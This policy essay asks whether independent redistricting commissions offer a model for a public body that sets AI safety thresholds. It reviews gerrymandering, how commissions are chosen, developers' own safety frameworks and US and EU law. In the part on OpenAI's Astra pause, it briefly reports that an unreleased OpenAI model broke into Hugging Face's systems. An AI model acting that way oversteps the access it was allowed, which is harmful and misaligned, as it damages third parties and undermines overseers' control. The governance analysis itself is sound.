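# Independent redistricting commissions as a model for setting AI safety thresholds

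## Redistricting commissions and AI safety thresholds

An independent redistricting commission is a public body that draws electoral districts in place of the politicians who run in them. Several US states have set one up out of concern that legislators who draw their own districts will protect their own seats. A similar concern applies to advanced AI. The companies that train and release AI systems largely decide for themselves how dangerous a system may become before it needs extra safeguards or must be withheld, and they earn money from releasing it. A public body modelled on the commissions might make that decision instead. How well the model applies to AI depends on the type of commission, since the name covers a wide range of institutions, including some that are little more than small groups of politicians.

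### Redistricting and gerrymandering

Redistricting is the redrawing of district boundaries, normally after each ten-yearly census. The law requires districts of roughly equal population, so the boundaries have to change as people move. After the 2020 census, a seat in the US House of Representatives covered about 760,000 people, according to the MIT Election Lab. States redraw districts for both their seats in Congress and their own legislatures, and in most states the legislature draws the maps. Districts of equal population can still be drawn in many ways, and gerrymandering means drawing them to favour a party, a group or the sitting members. The word dates from 1812, when Governor Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts signed a bill containing a district shaped like a salamander.

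*Measuring Political Gerrymandering* (Tapp, 2018) gives the example of a tiny state with five districts of ten voters each. The red party can count on 30 of the 50 voters, and the blue party on the other 20. One map puts six red and four blue voters in every district, so red wins all five seats with 60% of the vote. A second map, with no voter moving or changing party, puts six blue and four red voters in each of three districts and the remaining 18 red and two blue voters in the other two. Blue then wins three of the five seats with 40% of the vote.

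The blue mapmaker has used both packing and cracking. Packing crowds opponents into a few districts that they win by far more than they need, as happened to the 18 red voters. Cracking spreads opponents across districts where they fall short, as happened to the other 12. Both techniques waste the other side's votes, and both work even when districts are equal in size. In a similar exercise, the MIT Election Lab divides 100 voters, 50 for each party, into four districts. Depending on the district lines, the seats split two and two, or three to one in favour of either side.

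In most states a new map passes like any other bill, by majority vote and subject to the governor's veto. The legislators voting on it hold seats that the bill can make safer or take away, and their party's majority may also depend on it. The MIT Election Lab reports an estimate by Jeong and Shenoy (2024) that drawing the map raises a party's chance of winning a given House seat by roughly 11 percentage points. The Lab's research review also cites Kenny and colleagues (2023), who found that partisan gerrymanders largely cancel out across the country because both parties benefit from them, though this does little for a voter in a state where one party controls the map. In 2025 Texas enacted a new congressional map mid-decade with the clear aim of winning Republicans up to five more seats, and California voters responded by approving a map that added about five Democratic-leaning seats.

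### Where the count of thirteen comes from

Commissions differ in who sits on them and how much power they hold. Levitt's guide *Who draws the lines*, from Loyola Law School, sorts them into four types. An advisory commission recommends maps to the legislature, which decides. A backup commission draws the map only if the legislature fails to pass one. A politician commission draws the map itself, but office-holders may sit on it. An independent commission also draws the map itself, and its members may not hold political office. If it is fully independent, its maps also take effect without the legislature's approval. Iowa doesn't fit any of these types well, because nonpartisan legislative staff draw the maps there without seeing election data, and the legislature then votes on them.

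The count of 13 states with commissions comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan organisation that represents the legislatures. Underhill's *National Redistricting Review* (2018), written on the organisation's behalf for a Pennsylvania Senate committee, counted 13 states where a commission has primary responsibility for state legislative maps. In seven of them (Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, New Jersey and Washington), the commission is also responsible for congressional maps. The other six are Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, Missouri, Ohio and Pennsylvania. A table of voting rules a few pages earlier in the same document lists 14 commission states because it includes New York.

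West Hawaii Today published a different list of thirteen states in June 2015, when the Supreme Court upheld Arizona's commission. *A look at 13 states using redistricting commissions* covered every state where a commission had any role in congressional maps, even an advisory or backup one. Eight states are on both lists. The 2015 list leaves out Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, Missouri and Pennsylvania and includes Connecticut, Indiana, Iowa, Maine and New York instead. Ohio is on both lists, but for different bodies. The earlier list counts a commission dominated by office-holders that draws the state legislative map, while the 2015 list counts a six-member task force that only helped the legislature with the congressional map.

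The 2015 categories match those in a brief that the National Conference of State Legislatures had filed with the Court in support of Arizona's legislature. The organisation placed 37 states in the legislature category and 13 in the commission category, and added that legislators kept a substantive role in all but two of the 13. It had an obvious reason to stress how rare Arizona's arrangement was, but it seems to have been right on the facts.

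The following table shows the commissions in the thirteen states in Underhill's count, as they stood for the 2021 redistricting. Most of it comes from the League of Women Voters of New Mexico's *Redistricting Commissions for Congressional and Legislative Plans*. The last column also relies on Levitt and on *Redistricting Commissions in the 2021 Redistricting Cycle* (Hammitt, Leeper and Mulji, 2024), a study from the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that litigates redistricting cases.

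| State | Maps | Members | Who fills the seats | May office-holders sit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | State | 5 | Governor, legislative leaders, chief justice | No |
| Arizona | Both | 5 | Legislative leaders choose 4 from a screened pool; those 4 choose a chair | No |
| Arkansas | State | 3 | Governor, secretary of state, attorney general | They are the whole commission |
| California | Both | 14 | Auditors screen citizens; a lottery fills 8 seats; those 8 choose 6 more | No |
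| Colorado | Both | 12 on each of two commissions | Retired judges, partly by lottery | No |
| Hawaii | Both | 9 | Both parties in the legislature choose 8; those 8 choose a chair | Yes, no rule against it |
| Idaho | Both | 6 | Legislative leaders and party chairs | No |
| Missouri | State | 20 for each chamber | Governor, from party lists | Yes |
| Montana | Both | 5 | Legislative leaders choose 4; those 4 choose a chair | No |
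| New Jersey | Both | 10 (state), 13 (Congress) | Party chairs and, for Congress, legislative leaders | Yes |
| Ohio | State | 7 | Three statewide officials; legislative leaders choose 4 | Yes, three seats are theirs |
| Pennsylvania | State | 5 | Legislative leaders choose 4; those 4 choose a chair | Yes, except as chair |
| Washington | Both | 5, one without a vote | Legislative leaders choose 4; those 4 choose a chair | No |

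Arkansas and California are the extremes. The Arkansas commission consists of three elected politicians who serve because of the offices they hold, and any two of them can adopt a map. California's consists of citizens screened for recent political ties, and party leaders can only remove some names from the pool. A count that groups them together shows only that the legislature as a whole does not draw the map.

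The list has also changed since Underhill compiled it. It included Colorado because the state had an 11-member body, which could include up to four legislators. In 2018, voters replaced that body with two citizen commissions, one for congressional maps and one for state legislative maps. Michigan's voters created a 13-member citizen commission the same year. Virginia followed in 2020 with a 16-member commission. Half its members are legislators, and its maps need the General Assembly's approval. Colorado was already counted, so adding Michigan and Virginia raises the total from thirteen to fifteen, the number of states the League of Women Voters of New Mexico listed in 2021.

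New York and Utah are harder to classify. New York's voters approved a ten-member commission in 2014, but the legislature can amend the map and adopt its own version after rejecting the commission's proposals twice, so the commission is advisory in practice. Ballotpedia's *Redistricting commissions* still counts New York, as a hybrid, among sixteen states that use commissions for state legislative maps. Utah's voters created an explicitly advisory commission in 2018. The legislature repealed much of the measure in 2020, and a state court restored it in August 2025. For congressional maps alone, current totals range from nine states, in Pew Research Center's *In most U.S. states, legislatures have primary redistricting authority*, to eleven, at Ballotpedia. The difference comes entirely from how they treat New York and Virginia.

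The most important number for a comparison with AI is how many of these bodies are independent, and the sources disagree because they use different criteria. Levitt counts nine: Alaska, Arizona, California, Colorado, Idaho, Michigan, Montana, New York and Washington. Excluding New York, where the legislature can have the last word, leaves eight. Common Cause's *Independent and Advisory Citizen Redistricting Commissions* counts seven, because it also requires a balance between the parties, which Alaska's rules do not. Hammitt and colleagues accept only Arizona, California, Colorado and Michigan. They require real representation for voters who belong to neither main party, and they object to party leaders appointing members directly.

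Their stricter test has some merit. Washington bars sitting officials from its commission, yet three of the four voting members in 2021 were former state legislators. Four commissions therefore count as independent in the strict sense and eight in a looser one, and only three of the four were among the original thirteen. Even this small group is not settled. California has bypassed its commission for congressional maps through the 2030 election, according to the Pew Research Center. *Colorado voters reject mid-decade redistricting restrictions* (Stella, 2026) reports that voters there turned down a measure meant to keep the state out of the mid-decade redistricting contest that Texas had begun.

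### Thresholds for AI systems

An AI safety threshold is a line that triggers duties once a system crosses it. There are several kinds of threshold, and people with different kinds in mind can easily misunderstand each other.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a system needs extra safeguards or may not be released, such as the ability to guide a person with no scientific training through making a biological weapon. Nobody can measure such an ability directly, so someone has to choose a test and decide which result counts. That result is the evaluation threshold. A hypothetical developer might treat the biological threshold as reached once untrained volunteers using the system complete 50% more steps of a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work than volunteers with only a search engine. A compute threshold is a cruder measure, an amount of computation used in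 training above which legal duties apply regardless of what the system can do. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, and places heavier requirements on the companies that provide them.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose different uses for thresholds based on training computation, capabilities and risk. Training computation is easy to measure and to forecast before a system exists, but it tracks danger poorly, so they would use it only as a first filter for which systems deserve scrutiny. Capabilities track danger better and can trigger the safeguards themselves. A risk threshold is more basic than either and sets how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing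 should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

Koessler and colleagues would like AI companies to set such a figure first and then work out which capabilities would breach it. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they want companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions. They write that companies can start experimenting, but that regulators are ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to choose the figure.

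### The comparison as an argument

A threshold body would be a public body, independent of developers, that sets thresholds of this kind. The case for modeling one on a redistricting commission depends on three premises.

1. The people who now make the decision have a stake in how it comes out.
2. The decision can move to people who have no such stake.
3. Those people can make it well.

If all three hold, there is a good reason to move the decision, though not quite a proof, since "well" has to mean better than the people with the stake would do, after accounting for any knowledge and accountability lost in the move. There seems to be no established literature comparing the two institutions, so every step from one to the other is an inference rather than a finding of either field.

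The easiest part of the comparison to accept is that developers have a stake in where the threshold is set. A strict threshold can delay a release or make it more expensive, which gives a developer a reason to set a lenient one or to pick a test that its system will pass. Koessler and colleagues list preventing motivated reasoning among the benefits of fixing acceptable risk in advance. They also warn that a fixed limit creates an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates, so the conflict of interest would remain if an outside body set the threshold and the developer still did the measuring. A developer also has a reason to be cautious, because a disaster caused by its own system would hurt it badly. But it would bear only part of the harm, and it collects the revenue until something goes wrong.

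In redistricting, though, a seat one party gains by a gerrymander is a seat the other party loses, so there is always an organised, well-informed opponent with a motive to object. AI developers compete with each other too, but a loose threshold can suit all of them at once. The general public would carry the risk, and it has no equivalent of an opposition party taking part in the decision. This arguably makes the case for an outside decision-maker stronger in AI than in redistricting. It also means that seating rivals on the same body, as many of the thirteen states do, may achieve much less in AI.

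The thirteen states provide less evidence than their number suggests that the decision can really move to people without a stake in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Redistricting Commissions for Congressional Districts* (2021) observes that commissions with equal numbers from the two parties may balance partisan interests "rather than remove them entirely". Evidence for balancing interests is not automatically evidence for removing them. Virginia's commission mixed citizens with legislators, and Hammitt and colleagues cite accounts that the citizens, who had little preparation, often deferred to the legislators' specialised knowledge. This could happen more easily in the testing of AI systems, where much of the expertise belongs to people who work for developers, used to work for them or hope to. A skilled evaluator with no ties to the industry is probably a good deal harder to find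 than a voter with no ties to party politics.

Susan Myrick of the Civitas Institute, whom Ballotpedia quotes, argued in 2017 that redistricting is inherently partisan and that voters can at least hold elected officials to account for it at the ballot box, which they cannot do with "faceless bureaucrats". This objection to moving the decision has some force against a redistricting commission, but its force against a body that sets AI safety thresholds depends on whom that body replaces. Nobody elected the executives who set a developer's thresholds, so voters would lose no electoral control if the body took over from them. Myrick's objection would apply in full if the body took the decision from a legislature or from an agency that answers to one.

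The remaining premise, that people without a stake can decide well, assumes some agreement on what a good decision looks like. Redistricting has less of this agreement than one might expect. Tapp includes a third map of the 50 voters, on which red wins three of the five seats. This matches its 60% share of the vote, so the map is fair by simple proportionality. Another common test is to shift opinion evenly until the parties are level. On that test the map is biased towards red, which would still win three seats with half the votes. A third test, the efficiency gap, is the difference between the votes that the two parties waste, divided by all votes cast. Red wastes 15 votes here and blue wastes 10, a gap of 10% of the electorate. That is above the 8% that the measure's proponents suggested as a sign of gerrymandering in state elections, and it points to manipulation by blue. A commission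 with no stake in the outcome still has to choose among these tests, unless its constitution specifies one.

A redistricting commission works from census figures and past election results that exist before its members meet. A threshold body would be setting limits on harms that may never have occurred, using estimates that Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable to settle a decision alone. But some of its decisions would not be technical. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind any figure for acceptable risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty in both. Engineers have no special authority on those questions, and a panel of screened citizens might handle them well. The same panel could be lost when choosing the test. Such a panel may therefore be suited to setting capability thresholds, where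 the main issue is how much danger to tolerate, but not evaluation thresholds.

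## Who sets AI safety thresholds today

Twelve AI companies have adopted safety frameworks since 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI. A framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous abilities to look for in its systems and what to do when it finds one. No outside body has to approve a framework before it takes effect. Developers clearly have a stake in the result, but how far that stake distorts their decisions is harder to establish. The best evidence is the companies' record of revising their thresholds.

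### Who decides inside the companies

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four capability thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers systems that could replace the few world-class specialists able to design new ones. The third threshold covers systems with so much access and autonomy inside important institutions that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers systems that could automate the work of large research teams, especially in AI research.

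Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and help choose its directors. The same two officers make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' systems posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. The trust most resembles an independent commission, but its role in changing the thresholds is only consultative.

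OpenAI sets its own safety standards in its *Preparedness Framework*, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a system that has one needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

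OpenAI wrote the other document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet Californian and European law. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of human control over a model. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI considers too new a field. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but the final determination also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The general counsel, the heads of several safety and security teams and the executive leadership may propose changes. The legal department runs the process, and two boards receive any material change "for oversight".

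Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, uses "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. An alert threshold gives warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model trips the alert, Google investigates and may add safeguards. It may also decide that the model is still far from the critical level and move the alert threshold. Moving the threshold is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive, but a company could also do it because the alert was inconvenient. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A critique of the April version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found it an improvement overall but called its new section on governance thin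 and objected to its reliance on internal judgment.

All three companies therefore publish fairly specific descriptions of the dangers they are watching for, the capability thresholds, but decide for themselves whether a particular model has reached them. Outsiders have little say over the evaluation thresholds used to make that decision.

### How the thresholds have moved

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of its policy changes. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways the company fell short of its original policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer in scale that the policy called for between the model under test and one that might cross the threshold. The revised policy of October 2024 lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.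 Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that the science of evaluation could not yet support an exact buffer. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, but a company that misses a regulator's deadline usually can't respond by lengthening it.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision also weakened the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and operate autonomously. Reaching this threshold had automatically triggered stricter safeguards. After the revision, it triggered further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but not their immediate use, because Anthropic no longer believed that this ability justified the stricter standard at the level it had first chosen. In May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled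 employee who might steal a model. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees added little risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

Other changes made the rules stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Google's April 2026 version introduced "tracked capability levels", which trigger proportionate safeguards for significant risks below the critical levels.

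The threshold for automated AI research is harder to classify. Anthropic's earlier policy had a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than the company would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that has no entry-level threshold. The threshold for sabotage partly takes its place, and Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It also concedes that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding.

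A model reaches the remaining threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition refers to the overall pace of progress, not to how much AI speeds up research compared with what would have happened without it. For example, if progress without AI assistance would have fallen to half its former pace, and AI assistance restores it to that pace, AI has doubled the speed of research but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to catch acceleration. Both definitions are defensible, but Anthropic made the choice between them, and its own research would come under heavier safeguards if the other one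 applied.

All three companies give some weight to what their competitors do. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI added a clause to its framework in April 2025 allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google considers other publicly available models when deciding whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable. If those models are equally capable and poorly protected, releasing one more probably adds little danger.

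Anthropic has loosened its commitments the most. Until February 2026, it was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now presents its stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It commits to delaying a model capable of automating AI research in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not committed to delaying in a close race where a competitor with such a model lacks strong safeguards, which is arguably when a threshold matters most.

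Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to the developers with the weakest protections. GovAI concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place commitments it would not follow. But if Anthropic is right, the problem goes beyond any one company's self-interest, because even a developer that wanted a strict threshold could not realistically hold to it unless a common rule bound its competitors too.

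The best evidence on the developers' side comes from OpenAI. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further measures, including a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing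 power as the work it monitors.

So a developer with a lot of money at stake applied its own threshold, on incomplete evidence and at real cost. But the pause was partly a response to a recent incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI alone decided how long to stop and what protection would be enough to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out safeguards for release, and the model was on sale within days. None of this breached the framework, which permits the release of a Critical system if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may have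 judged the safeguards correctly, but it was judging them for a product it planned to sell.

Researchers have estimated how much a party's chance of winning a House seat rises when it controls the district map. There seems to be no equivalent figure for AI thresholds, and calculating one would probably require comparing current thresholds with ones chosen by disinterested people. Developers have the opportunity and a motive to loosen their thresholds, and they sometimes do so, usually for reasons that a disinterested body might also have accepted. This supports the premise that developers have a stake in where the thresholds are set, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are now too loose.

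### What public law fixes

The clearest numbers in law are amounts of computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings its developer under heavier rules. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach warrant it. Public institutions control this threshold. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

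The company then mostly decides for itself what it must achieve. The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't list forbidden capability levels. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. The tiers in OpenAI's framework are one result. Like the rule that electoral districts must have equal populations, this arrangement fixes something easy to count and leaves much discretion to whoever makes the remaining choices.

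California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and they face penalties if they don't follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no probability of such an incident above which a developer must withhold a model. Developers may change their thresholds as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A similar redistricting law would let legislators keep drawing their own districts as long as they published their criteria, followed them, and published any changes.

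A law that makes published promises enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it reserves partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document and describes its main policy as voluntary. Keeping the documents separate is practical because the laws use their own definitions, but it also means that the more ambitious commitments can appear in documents the companies did not write for the regulator.

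New York came closer to setting a public standard. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court decide what was unreasonable. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul is much closer to California's law and relies on published frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois added an annual outside audit in its 2026 law, SB 315. Having someone other than the developer examine its conduct is a real gain, but an auditor who checks a company against its own thresholds has no power to find them too lenient.

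### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed dates for carrying it out. Under the schedule reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance.

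The controls concern how models behave during use and testing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face break-in. However, the minimum standards are internal, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards. The companies also hire their own auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The published schedule does not require auditors, or anyone else outside the companies, to decide what level of capability is too dangerous to release.

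### Who would decide under the federal proposals

Several proposals from the summer of 2026 would change who makes at least part of the decision. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares them in the most detail. Fathom is an advocacy organisation that has spent two years promoting independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are expert bodies that government licenses to test AI systems against public safety standards. Its ranking of the proposals follows from that commitment, but the differences it describes are useful whether or not one supports IVOs. The table uses Fathom's account of each proposal. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Department of Commerce.

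| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests the system | What government can do about a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Attorneys general can ask a court to intervene |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | CAISI | Qualified independent evaluators | Block or deter its deployment |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No public body; CAISI sets only the audit method | An auditor the developer hires | Give advice |

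Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which precedes a formal bill. Under the draft, an IVO that found a noncompliant system or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states. They could seek penalties or a court order, so a judge would have to order any halt. Anthropic's framework would give the government a more direct power to stop a release. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay alongside the framework and has used aviation as his model, where a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

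OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would build on the laws already passed or pending in California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this approach "reverse federalism". The Californian model lets developers set their own thresholds, and a federal version would probably do the same. It would, however, give government more information about the companies' conduct.

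Anthropic, itself a leading developer, supports an outside decision-maker in its own safety policy. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and determine which arguments for a system's safety are adequate. This proposal may be partly self-interested, since a large company with an established safety team could afford such a system more easily than a new competitor, although Anthropic does ask that smaller developers be spared unnecessary burdens. But on the main point the proposal goes against Anthropic's interest, because the company would give up its own final say.

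Even the stronger proposals leave open who really decides. Fathom favours having CAISI set outcomes because an outcome standard fixes what "safe enough" means, but it does so only if it is precise. If CAISI required only that a system pose no unreasonable risk of catastrophe, each IVO would have to decide what was unreasonable, and developers would have a motive to look for the most lenient IVO. CAISI is also part of the executive branch, so giving it the decision would move control from developers to whichever administration was in power. That would make the decision less independent than those of the Arizona or California commissions.

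The states have taken smaller steps. According to Fathom, Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026 and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, while California has considered a standards commission in SB 813. The June proposals had produced no binding federal standard by the time of the September accord. *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, an article by Li (李) for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urging companies in September to start on shared standards without waiting for legislation. It also cited a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for such standards.

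An industry body could solve the problem of careless competitors among its members, but it would do less about their shared interest in a lenient standard. Redistricting commissions made up of sitting politicians from both parties have much the same problem, because the members can settle their rivalry by drawing safe seats for all of themselves.

### The developers' case for keeping the decision

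Developers know more about their systems than anyone else. They see a model throughout its training, and some of the relevant evidence exists only inside the company. Google, for instance, judges whether its models can automate AI research partly by how much they have sped up its own research. A threshold body would have to get such information from the companies and would need enough expertise to notice if something was missing. This mainly shows that developers must take part in the measuring, and it gives them no special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

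AI companies can also act quickly. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, and announced restrictions the next day. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. In 2024 it stopped having its board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate ones were changing too often. A public body that had to give notice, take comments and hold a vote could easily end up enforcing a test that newer models had made meaningless. This is a strong argument against writing evaluation thresholds into law, but a weaker one against a public decision on how much harm to tolerate, which need not change with every new model. Companies can also loosen their thresholds as quickly as they can tighten them.

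It seems better to let developers set their own thresholds because they can be sued for the harm their systems do, while members of a public body generally can't be sued for choosing a bad threshold. A public threshold might even weaken a company's incentive to be careful, if the company could defend itself by showing it had met the standard. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care rather than a complete defence, so a public threshold need not have this effect unless the law creating the threshold body also protects companies from lawsuits. Liability deters the worst outcomes least, because a company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance cover. It may be adequate for a system that causes $10 million of damage, but it is a poor substitute for a threshold when the danger is a pandemic.

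### A decision that no law assigned

AI developers set the safety thresholds for their own products, largely because no law gives the decision to anyone. A developer's threshold binds nobody else. Redistricting reformers, by contrast, transferred a power that already existed in law. Before Arizona's voters created their commission in 2000, the legislature drew the districts, and its maps bound every candidate and voter in the state. The reformers changed who drew the maps and did not have to establish that maps should be binding.

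A threshold body could set meaningful limits only if a legislature first made it unlawful to release a system above them without the required safeguards. Redistricting commissions inherited this kind of legal backing. Without it, even an independent and expert threshold body would have about the same standing as an advisory commission, whose maps the legislature is free to ignore. Developers outside the body's jurisdiction could also carry on under looser rules, a problem redistricting commissions don't face because a state's districts can't move. This is why Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules.

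A threshold body might be politically easier to create than a redistricting commission in one respect. Under redistricting reform, legislators usually have to give up control over their own seats, and reformers in Arizona, California and Michigan used ballot initiatives to bypass them. Legislators who created a threshold body would limit private companies' power without giving up any of their own.

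## How members are chosen, screened and removed

Legislators who created a body to set AI safety thresholds would have to decide who sits on it and who picks them. Some states try to keep politicians from choosing the people who draw their districts, but every one of these states still lets someone influence the selection. Their procedures differ mainly in who has that influence, at which step, and how much.

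### How six states fill the seats

In California, auditors do most of the screening. Under the California Government Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021), any registered voter can apply, and the State Auditor removes applicants with conflicts of interest. The State Auditor then draws three experienced auditors by lot, one from each of the two largest parties and one from neither. These three choose the 60 applicants they consider most qualified, 20 from each of these groups. They look for analytical skill, impartiality and an appreciation of the state's diversity, and they may not discuss the applicants with legislators while they are choosing.

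The majority and minority leaders of both chambers may then each strike up to two names from each group. They can remove up to 24 names in all, which leaves at least 36. The State Auditor draws eight members from those names, three from each party and two from neither. The eight choose the last six, two from each group, by a vote that needs support from all three groups.

The three auditors have the most opportunity to influence the selection, since nobody reviews whom they judge most qualified. Drawing them by lot makes it hard to install a sympathetic auditor. According to the Joint Legislative Audit Committee's *State Auditor Selection Process* (2024), the governor picks the State Auditor from a list of three, but this gives the governor no say in which auditors are drawn.

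The leaders can't use strikes to seat anyone, but they can change the odds. Each candidate in a party group has a 15% chance of being drawn if nobody uses a strike. If the leaders use all eight, each remaining candidate has a 25% chance. Two allied leaders can remove four people from a group of 20, and those four may be the only ones with a particular background or opinion. *Unlocking Fair Maps*, by Wang, Andre and Vicuña, reports that the strikes in the last cycle raised the odds of a draw with no Latino members. The draw produced none, in a state that is 40% Latino, and the first eight members had to correct this when they chose the other six.

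Michigan relies far more on random selection and never assesses applicants' skills. The Michigan Constitution's *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts* requires the secretary of state to mail applications to 10,000 randomly chosen voters, and anyone else who is eligible may apply. The secretary of state then randomly draws 200 applicants, 60 from each major party and 80 from neither, using statistical weights so that each group resembles the state's population. Four legislative leaders may each strike up to five names. A second random draw selects the 13 members, four from each major party and five from neither.

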